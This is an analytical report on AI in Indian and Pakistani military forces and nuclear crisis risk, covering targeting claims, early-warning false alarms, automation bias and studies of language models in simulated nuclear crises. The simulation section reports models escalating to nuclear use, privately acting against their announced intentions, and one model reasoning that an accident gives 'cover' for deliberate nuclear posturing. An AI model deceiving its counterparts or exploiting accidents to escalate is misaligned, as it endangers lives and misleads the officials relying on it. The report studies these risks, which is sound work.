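Senior Pakistani officers make their ambitions clear. In February 2026 the air chief, Zaheer Ahmed Baber Sidhu, said his service had revised its doctrine and built its own "multi-domain Kill Chain" (ARY News, *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'*, 2026). A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The naval chief, Admiral Naveed Ashraf, said in November that AI and information technology were reshaping warfare (Gilani, *AI, Information Technology Reshaping Modern Warfare*, 2026). Four days earlier, India's Integrated Defence Staff had publicised a seminar called "AI vs AI: New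 Frontier of Warfare", where speakers discussed AI-enabled weapons and ways to counter autonomous systems (Prokerala, *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness*, 2026). Speeches and seminars are poor evidence of what either country's forces have in service.

### The Indian Army's 94%

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the May 2025 conflict, gave the most detailed official account of AI's role in it at a press briefing in Delhi on 6 October 2025. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, the Army brought together 23 applications to give commanders a picture of the battlefield and to assess damage after strikes. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors appeared on a single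 screen. A weather program also forecast conditions for long-range artillery, though reports of the briefing differ on whether it did so 48 or 72 hours ahead.

One application collects and analyses electronic intelligence. Radars transmit on characteristic frequencies, and units tend to keep the same equipment when they move, so an analyst who has followed these signals for years can often identify the unit behind a new signal. The Army trained a model to do this using about 26 years of data from Indian agencies and the armed services, and added live data during the fighting.

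Sahni said the Army achieved 94% accuracy, which let it pinpoint where "a gun or missile unit" would be. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as giving "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistani sensors. He may have been describing two separate results or rounding the same one. The Tribune's headline described the figure as accuracy "in targeting", but hitting a gun requires more than locating it.

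ThePrint's report gives no test method, and without one the 94% figure means little. If Pakistan had 100 guns in a sector, a program could correctly mark 94 of them but also mark 94 empty fields, and half of the strikes based on it would hit nothing. The Army also needed some way of knowing where the guns really were. If it scored the model on old records, the result might not hold in a war, when units hide, switch off their radars and put out decoys. In statements to the Security Council, India's Permanent Mission to the UN mentions an Indian framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence. Published results from that framework would be far better evidence than a percentage from the officer who had run the systems.

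Sahni described these as decision-support systems. He said that humans remained in the loop, and nothing contradicts him. The Army was also upgrading the systems with a military large language model that he expected to be in use within about six months, or by around April 2026.

The program that locates missile units is probably the most relevant to Pakistan's nuclear forces, since some of those units have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Sahni spoke of guns and missile units near the border, where Pakistan's shortest-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, would have to deploy in a war. It is not publicly known whether the model can distinguish a Nasr unit from a conventional one.

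### Automated air defence

India's air force connects its radars, communications and weapons through the Integrated Air Command and Control System. Deccan Chronicle's *DCAS* (2026) quotes the deputy chief of the air staff as saying that August that "the sensors, communication and the shooter are all integrated". This is probably the automated network that did not classify the returning helicopter as hostile at Srinagar in 2019.

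A network of this kind merges reports from several radars into one track for each object. It compares the track with flight plans and transponder replies, labels the object as friendly, hostile or unknown, and passes the track to a missile or gun crew within range. Officers need this help when hundreds of drones arrive in one night, as India says they did on 8–9 May 2025. But engineers can program all of these steps as fixed rules, without machine learning. Public descriptions show that the Indian network is automated, but it remains unclear how much of it is AI.

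Official boasts about the conflict should be treated with the same caution. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau says the air force bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. If true, that is evidence of good electronic warfare, which may or may not have involved AI.

AI in conventional air defence bears more directly on nuclear decisions than AI that gives battlefield advice, because some of the same radars may also have to recognise a nuclear attack. Neither government has published which radars it would rely on for this. An AI error in an air defence network could therefore become an error in nuclear warning, even if neither country installed the AI for that purpose.

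### Missile factories and nuclear-capable aircraft

Saalman's survey for SIPRI, published in February 2026, covers India but not Pakistan. The clearest link in the survey between AI and Indian nuclear weapons is in manufacturing. In February 2025 the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory, a government missile laboratory, reportedly said the lab was using AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Software can compare data on materials, aerodynamics and propulsion to predict how a design will perform and catch flaws before assembly.

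The claim is plausible but rests on a report by an Indian defence news site. The survey describes all three missile families as carriers of nuclear warheads, which seems wrong for Akash, an air defence missile that Kristensen and Korda do not count in India's nuclear arsenal. For the Agni and Prithvi, better manufacturing would affect nuclear risk indirectly. Fewer faulty parts would make a missile more likely to work when its launch is ordered, which is the "always" half of the always/never problem, and might also prevent some accidents.

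The survey's evidence on aircraft is weaker. It lists the Rafale fighter as nuclear-capable and says one version has a Thales processor that handles images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. One article it cites, from November 2024, is about an upgrade to the jet's reconnaissance pod. India had received the last of its Rafales two years earlier, so they may not have the processor. In any case, Kristensen and Korda assign India's nuclear bombs to the Jaguar and the Mirage 2000H. Saalman writes that it is unclear how much AI those two aircraft have, but suggests that the Indian Mirages may have some because France has upgraded its own. That is a guess, since France's upgrade came from a French programme for French aircraft.

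According to the survey, the Indian Navy is "thought to be" adding AI to the system that monitors propulsion, electrical power and damage on its new warships, including nuclear vessels. This would help keep a submarine running but has little to do with its missiles. India is also developing underwater drones that could watch other countries' nuclear vessels. These could eventually matter more than anything in the factories, because they might help find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

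The Indian company Grene Robotics sells Indrajaal, an AI-enabled system designed to protect sites such as nuclear installations from drones. After the apparent accident at the Kirana Hills, both countries have an obvious use for such equipment. But a system that shoots down a drone over a nuclear site gives local commanders less reason to wait and find out where the drone came from.

Saalman's finding that Indian envoys avoid discussing AI in nuclear command rests on interviews from 2018, but most of the discussion still comes from retired officers and academics. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, by Patil and Rahul Rawat, considers how AI could influence India's arsenal and cautions about false warnings of attack. Patil once worked at India's National Security Council Secretariat, but the brief gives the authors' views and does not show what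 the government has built.

### The Golden Eagle exercise and foreign suppliers

Pakistan's best-documented use of AI is an air force exercise, Golden Eagle, which ended on 9 February 2026 in the country's southern air command. Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026) reports that the exercise set two forces against each other and focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations", in which aircraft, sensors and commanders share data over one network. Piloted aircraft worked alongside attack drones and loitering munitions while facing interference. A new command centre at Air Headquarters in Islamabad ran the exercise.

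Dawn's *PAF successfully completes 'Golden Eagle' training exercise* (2026) quotes the military's statement at length, so the two reports amount to one source. The statement does not name any AI system or specify which tasks software performed. The drones might have chosen their own targets, or pilots on the ground might have flown them throughout. Still, the exercise shows that the Pakistan Air Force is building its training around AI and wants India to know this.

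Neither report mentions nuclear weapons. However, the Pakistani air force, which is adopting AI-enabled command, also flies the Mirages that Kristensen and Korda assign to the country's nuclear bombs. Pakistan has not disclosed whether the new command centre would handle those aircraft in a crisis.

Much of Pakistan's equipment comes from China and Turkey. The APLN commentary names Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and Chinese CH-4 drones. After the May 2025 fighting, India displayed pieces of Chinese PL-15 missiles and Turkish drones that it called "Yiha" or "YEEHAW", according to the Press Information Bureau. At his October briefing, Sahni spoke of "overt and covert support from China to Pakistan". This evidence shows that the two countries supply weapons, but not that they also supply AI models or targeting software, although modern drones come with their makers' software installed.

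A country that buys such weapons instead of building them may not know how the software decides that an object is a radar or a tank, and may not be able to test it properly. India has the same problem with its Israeli loitering munitions. Sarvam's agreement reflects a wish to avoid it, calling for AI that India builds and runs on its own infrastructure.

### What Pakistanis say about AI and nuclear command

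Pakistani officials and researchers write much more about the danger of AI in nuclear command than their counterparts in the Indian government. The Government of Pakistan's *Submission of Views by Pakistan in accordance with UNGA resolution 79/239*, a 2025 paper for the UN, warns that AI in NC3 could cause miscalculation and accidents. Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges other nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The paper also warns that AI surveillance could give a state false confidence that it can find and destroy its opponent's nuclear forces. It does not name India, but a figure like the Indian Army's 94% could create this confidence.

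Think tanks in Islamabad hold a similar view. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2025), from the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI), says that faster data processing helps win conventional battles but describes "serious concerns" about using AI for nuclear command and control. Mirza and Mujahid (2025) examine AI-augmented weapons as a problem for stability between India and Pakistan. An article in The Friday Times in December 2024 discussed whether any state should hand its nuclear deterrent to machines, but its questions about South Asia covered only India's adoption of AI.

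The concentration on India leaves Pakistan's forces underexamined. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that autonomous munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles had reportedly been used for the first time between nuclear-armed states, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*. He was presumably referring to India's Harops and BrahMos missiles. Pakistan warns in its UN paper that war at "machine speed" leaves too little time for diplomacy. Nine months after the May fighting, Pakistan's air force held an exercise to validate "high-tempo operations" with its own loitering munitions.

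The closest Pakistan has come to an official statement about new technology in its own nuclear forces was in May 2024, when Khalid Kidwai, adviser to the National Command Authority, said the nuclear programme "will be stronger by benefiting from" emerging technologies, as Dawn reported. He did not mention AI, and the phrase could cover anything from better missile guidance to secure communications. At the same seminar, a senior official of the Strategic Plans Division listed emerging technologies among the threats to the programme. The two statements are compatible, and Pakistan probably sees AI as a danger if India uses it and a possible benefit to its own forces.

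### How far secrecy limits the evidence

Neither India nor Pakistan has officially said that it uses AI to warn its leaders of a nuclear attack or to carry out a launch. Because both countries disclose little about nuclear command, it is hard to tell what this silence means. Feroz Hassan Khan's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) describes a "culture of secrecy and deliberate ambiguity" around Pakistan's programme, and India's main public document on nuclear command is still its short statement of 2003. Armed forces publicise non-nuclear uses of AI because these impress voters and may deter an enemy. They have much less reason to publicise the software in a nuclear headquarters, since doing so would mostly help hackers.

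There are other reasons to think AI has no role in nuclear launch. According to the APLN commentary, neither country has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions, and NDTV reported that India told a UN session that human accountability must remain central in military AI. The way warheads are stored is stronger evidence than either government's statements. As long as most warheads are kept apart from their missiles, a program with launch authority could launch very little in peacetime. India's submarine patrols may be an exception, but nobody has produced evidence that software could fire the submarines' missiles without the crew.

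The lack of evidence that AI is used for warning and advice is very weak evidence that it isn't, because a program that sorts radar tracks or summarises intelligence can run on existing computers and would not show up in satellite photographs. A general promise of human control would not reveal much either, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds "limited clarity on national positions" and no shared definition of human control.

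AI could also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. In a crisis, India's national security advisor would presumably brief the prime minister on where Pakistan's missile units were. Since May 2025, part of that briefing could come from the Army's model, which was built for artillery and conventional strikes. The prime minister might then weigh a nuclear threat based on AI output, even if India had kept AI out of its NC3 entirely.

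## What AI warnings and AI advice could do in a nuclear crisis

If radar indicated that a missile was heading for New Delhi or Islamabad, the prime minister would have a few minutes at most to decide whether to believe the warning. Artificial intelligence could help by filtering out false alarms, but it could also produce one so quickly and with such apparent precision that nobody questioned it.

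### Flight times and the time left to decide

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated how long ballistic missiles would take to fly between likely launch sites and targets in India and Pakistan. The distances still apply, although the missiles have changed since then. After its engine burns out, a missile travelling a short distance coasts under gravity for about √(2d/g) seconds, where d is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For the 581 km from Sargodha air base in Pakistan to New Delhi, this is a little under six minutes. The engine burn and the descent through the atmosphere add about a minute each.

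| Launch site | Target | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra, India | Lahore | 608 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra, India | Karachi | 1,128 km | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 km | 11 minutes |
| Near Karachi, Pakistan | Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 13 minutes |

These times assume the most fuel-efficient path. A missile with range to spare can also fly a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, which would let it cover about 600 km in roughly five minutes without rising above 54 km. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group, gives similar times of about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. Cruise missile flight times vary more. According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*,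 a BrahMos from northern or central India reaches Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles need ten to fifteen minutes to reach India.

Because radar cannot see below the horizon, a radar at Ambala, 437 km from Sargodha, would first detect a missile launched from Sargodha 87 seconds into its five-minute flight, at a height of about 30 km. The radar would then have to track the missile for about 20 seconds to establish that it was heading for a target in India and was not on a test flight. By then about 110 seconds would have passed, leaving a little over three minutes for officers to check the warning and reach the prime minister, and for the prime minister to decide and send an order.

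Planners designed US procedures for a half-hour missile flight from the Soviet Union, and those procedures bring the president into the discussion about four minutes after a launch. By then, a missile on the fast path from Sargodha would be a minute from New Delhi. The United States needs about two more minutes to issue a launch order and another three to get its land-based missiles out of their silos.

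Mian and colleagues conclude that leaders would have "no time at all for consultations or deliberation" and that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". If a government decided in advance to wait out the attack, the warning would hardly affect its decision, but if it decided to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war. In the newspaper article *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) argued that both countries should therefore give up early-warning systems.

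The estimate of the time available is generous in assuming that the radar is directly under the missile's path. But it may be too pessimistic overall, because the three-minute limit applies only to a government that believes it must fire before the incoming missiles land. India's submarines give it a growing reason to wait, and Pakistan could not fire that fast while it stores its warheads separately. A false alarm today would be more likely to set off hours of preparation on both sides than an immediate launch.

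### How much one alarm should count

Early-warning systems often produce false alarms. Between 1977 and 1984, US systems gave an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year. About 5% of these, or roughly one every three days, needed further analysis. The causes ranged from flocks of geese to the rising moon. Engineers cannot remove the problem by adjusting the radar, because making it more sensitive to weak echoes also makes it detect more birds and patches of disturbed air, while making it less sensitive causes it to miss some missiles.

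Because attacks are so rare, even a very good sensor will be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. The following numbers are purely illustrative, since neither government publishes real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, and in a period without an attack it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then:

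(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Imagining ten million such periods makes it easier to see why. An attack takes place in 1,000 of them, and the sensor detects 990. The sensor also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 9,999,000 periods without an attack. The table shows what happens if leaders act only when a second sensor of the same quality also reports an attack.

| Sensors | Alarms during real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means attack |
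|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two, where one in ten false alarms fools both | 980 | 1,000 | About 50% |
| Two, with the same errors | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |

The second sensor's value depends almost entirely on how independent its errors are from the first's. A radar and a satellite work on different physical principles, so in theory their errors are unrelated. But if the same program interprets data from both, or if engineers trained two programs on the same records, the software could make the same mistake twice. Leaders would see two systems agree and could mistake a 9% chance of attack for a 99% chance.

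The United States came close to an error of this kind in January 1968. It kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. The bomber crashed near the base. Mian and colleagues point out that if it had hit the radar, US commanders would have lost contact with both at once and had two apparent signs of a Soviet attack.

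The result also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis leads them to put the chance at 1 in 100, the same alarm from a single sensor means a 91% chance of attack. That figure is correct if the 1 in 100 estimate is sound. But in February 2019, by Mike Pompeo's account, each government wrongly believed that the other was preparing its nuclear weapons. A program that used such a belief would give a high, precise-looking figure that came mostly from that mistake.

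### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were at their worst in years, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

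Sunlight had also produced the reports of four more launches, which seemed to confirm the first. The ground radars were the independent second sensor, but Petrov had to judge the warning before they could have detected anything, because an American missile would have stayed below their horizon for many minutes.

India and Pakistan would have an advantage in checking satellite alarms. Over such short distances, radar would detect a real launch only half a minute to a minute after an infrared satellite did, so an alarm that radar didn't confirm could quickly be identified as false. A country would need both kinds of sensor, and in 2003 neither country had the satellites.

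Petrov's best argument for treating the warning as false was that the United States would have been foolish to start a nuclear war with five missiles. That argument would be weaker in South Asia, where a neighbour might well try to kill the other side's leaders with two or three. An Indian or Pakistani officer or program that dismissed every warning of a small attack as a false alarm might dismiss a real one.

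### Trusting the software too much or too little

Petrov resisted automation bias, but another officer might give in to it. Suppose a screen labels a radar track as a ballistic missile with 97% confidence. The program has been right about thousands of earlier tracks, nearly all of them aircraft or test launches. The officer has perhaps 20 seconds and one piece of contrary evidence, a recent image showing no launcher at the supposed launch site. If the officer reports the label without mentioning the image, everyone further up the chain, including the prime minister, gets a firmer warning than the evidence supports.

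Improving the program may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A nuclear warning program could correctly report for years that nothing was happening, so officers would have little practice doubting it when it raised an alarm.

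People have died both when crews relied too much on automation and when a crew ignored it. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to two accidents that killed three service members. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), established practice had also favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The 2019 shootdown at Srinagar resembled the Vincennes case more than the Patriot accidents.

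Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people defer to AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia but not India or Pakistan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden image whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. When the recommendation was attributed to an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

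This suggests that knowing a little about AI makes people defer to it more than knowing nothing does. The differences are modest, however, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The researchers take this as some evidence that military education helps, but say they cannot prove it.

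A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing. If skill is the explanation, the result is less encouraging for nuclear warning, because no officer has practised on a real nuclear attack.

### Deceived sensors, tracked launchers and shared networks

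Someone could also cause a false warning on purpose, or while trying to do something else. A program that recognises military units by their radar signals, as the Indian Army's does, can mistake an imitation for the real unit. Suppose Pakistan used a common military deception, placing a transmitter in an empty valley and broadcasting the signature of a missile unit to draw Indian strikes away from the real one. If the real unit had nuclear-capable missiles, Indian software could report that these had left their base, and Indian leaders could conclude that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear strike, though Pakistan had not meant to send a nuclear signal.

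Deception can also hide real preparations. India concealed its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests from US reconnaissance satellites, which were far better than anything Pakistan had. Governments that remember this will find it hard to feel reassured when an AI system detects no unusual activity at the other side's storage sites.

AI could create danger even when it is accurate. Pakistan's land-based missiles, which carry most of its warheads, survive partly because their launchers can move and hide. In 2003, Mian and colleagues calculated that continuous surveillance of the 1,100 km between Karachi and Islamabad would take 100 of the best commercial satellites, one behind another, which could take pictures only by day and through clear skies. Many more satellites now fly, and those with radar can see through cloud and at night. They produce more images than human analysts can examine,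 but AI is good at searching them.

If Pakistan believed that India could use AI to find Pakistani launchers, this would add to the pressure that India's canister-stored missiles already create. Pakistan might disperse its launchers early, fit warheads sooner or pre-delegate authority to fire. India could interpret any of these steps as preparation for an attack.

Tracking would have to be almost perfect before India could rely on it to disarm Pakistan. If Pakistan dispersed 50 launchers and India had an independent 94% chance of finding each one, the accuracy the Indian Army reports for its own model, the chance of finding all 50 would be less than 5%. On average three would survive, enough to destroy three cities. This should deter any sensible Indian leader, but it may not reassure Pakistani planners. They do not know India's real figure, and they would have to worry about Indian leaders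 who overtrusted the software.

Entanglement of conventional and nuclear networks adds another danger. An air force planning a conventional raid has good reason to break into the enemy's air defence network and blank its screens, which could also cut off nuclear warning just as bombs start to fall. If the network uses AI, the intruder could instead alter the program's training data or settings. The screens would then look normal but show some wrong labels, and engineers might take days to find the fault.

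### How AI could make a mistaken war less likely

The best argument for AI in nuclear warning comes from the false-alarm calculation. If software cut the sensor's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks, the chance that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from 9% to about 50%, and leaders would face a tenth as many false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. States that want to reduce the risk of accidental war should therefore use AI in their warning systems mainly to reject false alarms.

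AI should be good at recognising false alarms. Radar operators have recorded many birds, aircraft and odd reflections, so a program would have plenty of examples to learn from. It could also make some checks much faster than people can. In 1980 the US warning centre received satellite and radar warnings of an attack, although the ground stations had reported no such data. Officers were supposed to assess a warning within three minutes, but they needed eight to dismiss this one, as long as a missile's normal flight from Sargodha to New Delhi. Even simple software could compare such a warning with the original sensor data in seconds.

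Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, though, so engineers could not measure how often their filter would wrongly reject one. Deciding how strict to make the filter is the always/never problem again. A country whose weapons would survive a first strike can fairly easily choose a strict filter, because it loses little by ignoring a true warning for ten minutes and could lose everything by believing a false one. A country that fears losing its weapons would want a more lenient one.

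Companies that sell warning systems also promise more time. In an interview reported by The Week (2026), Anirudh Sharma, founder of the Indian space firm Digantara, argues that detecting missiles earlier helps with interception and with controlling escalation. Sharma has a commercial interest in this claim, and physics limits the benefit. Even a satellite that detected every missile as soon as it cleared the clouds would gain less than a minute over a radar. Faster software might save part of the 20 seconds the radar needs for tracking.

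AI would help more in the days before an alarm. If it examined satellite images every few hours and found no activity at the other side's storage sites, leaders would have good reason to doubt a sudden alarm. But a system that can confirm that launchers are at their bases can also help to target them. It would reassure both sides only if each were confident that its weapons would survive an attack even if the other side were watching them. India, which has submarines, could be confident of this much more easily than Pakistan.

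### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise a different question because they can recommend actions as well as report events. Researchers have tested them in simulated crises since at least 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old.

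In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a harder test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

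The models used nuclear weapons readily. Claude used them at least on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. The other side reduced its level of force in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25% of the time.

One result that bears directly on South Asia concerns time pressure. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios.

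The simulation also created accidents by replacing a player's chosen action with a more violent one in a small share of turns. Only that player was told it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes treated them as opportunities. Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Two of the three all-out nuclear wars occurred because an accident raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. India was slow to admit its mistake after the 2022 missile accident but did not try to exploit it, and an AI adviser that suggested doing so would be dangerous.

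Payne's games probably exaggerate how aggressive a model would be as an adviser. They involved superpowers competing for territory, and every game ended with a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to compromise. The players also had no ministers to object to their decisions, and no lives were at stake. The study shows that these models can reason their way to nuclear use when a game rewards toughness, but not how often an Indian or Pakistani official would follow such advice.

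The study by Jensen and colleagues is more relevant to South Asia because the decision-makers in it are real countries. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models what a named country should do. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The table shows how often they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

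| Country the model advised | Average of eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% (Llama) | 12.6% (GLM) |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% (ERNIE) | 16.3% (GLM) |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% (ERNIE) | 34.6% (GLM) |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% (Claude) | 55.0% (GLM) |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended actual nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, a far lower rate than in Payne's games. The results evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, and neither figure reliably estimates what a model would advise in a real crisis.

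All eight models recommended nuclear options more often for Pakistan than for India in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, because Pakistan's policy does rely on threatening early nuclear use. The models probably learned this from published writing about Pakistan. It could still be harmful. A Pakistani officer might ask such a model for advice to find out whether his country's declared policy made sense in the crisis at hand, and he would get that policy back as if it were an independent judgement.

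The models also answered inconsistently. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models significantly more likely to recommend nuclear options, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Staff writing to a model during a crisis would very likely include similar sentences.

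In the benchmark's arms control scenarios, the models advised India or Pakistan against cooperating with an agreement about three-quarters of the time, compared with 59% to 65% for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The models could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers repeated a sample of these questions and allowed the models to reject both options, they did so in more than half of their answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead. The main figures therefore overstate the models' opposition to agreements.

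None of these simulations had Indian or Pakistani participants, and none depicted a crisis over Kashmir. Jensen and colleagues left current alliances out of their scenarios so they could swap one country for another. They also asked every question in English, although earlier research found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The results may not be the same in Hindi or Urdu. The fixed choices also left out private messages and requests for more information, which are probably the most useful things an adviser could suggest in the first minutes after an alarm.

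### Threats to launch automatically

A government might also try to frighten an opponent by letting it know that a machine would launch its weapons. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, tests whether such automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Some participants read about a threat that an automated system would carry out, and others read about one that left the decision to people.

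The public found the automated threat more credible, presumably because a leader who has handed over control cannot back down. It is less clear that such threats work, since automation did not significantly increase people's willingness to give in during the second public study, a harder test. Making automated threats also had drawbacks in the experiment. British respondents' reactions to a scenario about Estonia may be poor predictors of how Indian ministers, who have lived with Pakistani nuclear threats for decades, would react.

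Neither India nor Pakistan has threatened to launch nuclear weapons automatically. Pakistan would have more reason to hint at such a threat, because its deterrent depends on convincing India that it would use nuclear weapons early in a war it was losing. But an Indian leader who believed the hint would have to assume that a false alarm could trigger a Pakistani launch before anyone could stop it. In a crisis, that would give India a reason to strike the launchers first.

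## The agreements between India and Pakistan on nuclear risk

Since 1988 India and Pakistan have signed six main documents under which they are supposed to explain their military activities, keep their forces apart or refrain from attacking each other's nuclear sites. Explanations matter because an officer who doubts an alarm can check it against other sensors, but only the other country can explain what its forces are doing. Diplomats call these agreements confidence-building measures, a term for steps such as notices, hotlines and data exchanges that lower the chance of one country misreading the other, whether or not the steps are legally binding.

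| Document | Main duties | Duration and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 non-attack agreement | Take no action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear sites; exchange lists of them each 1 January | Binding; no end date |
| 1991 airspace agreement | Keep combat aircraft 10 km from the other's airspace; investigate accidental violations | Binding once ratified; no end date; India invoked it in 1999 |
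| 1991 exercises agreement | Give notice of major exercises; keep warships three nautical miles apart | Both governments invoked it in September 2026 |
| 1999 Lahore memorandum | Report at once any incident that could lead to nuclear war | Probably a political commitment; no end date |
| 2005 missile test agreement | Give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Binding; renews automatically every five years |
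| 2007 accidents agreement | Report at once any serious accident with nuclear weapons | Binding, but the last announced term ended in February 2022 |

### The promise not to attack nuclear sites

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes repeated intelligence reports of Indian attack plans between 1982 and 1985. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer any strike by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The fear began to fade in December 1985, when Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

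Officials needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, and Pakistan eventually dropped it.

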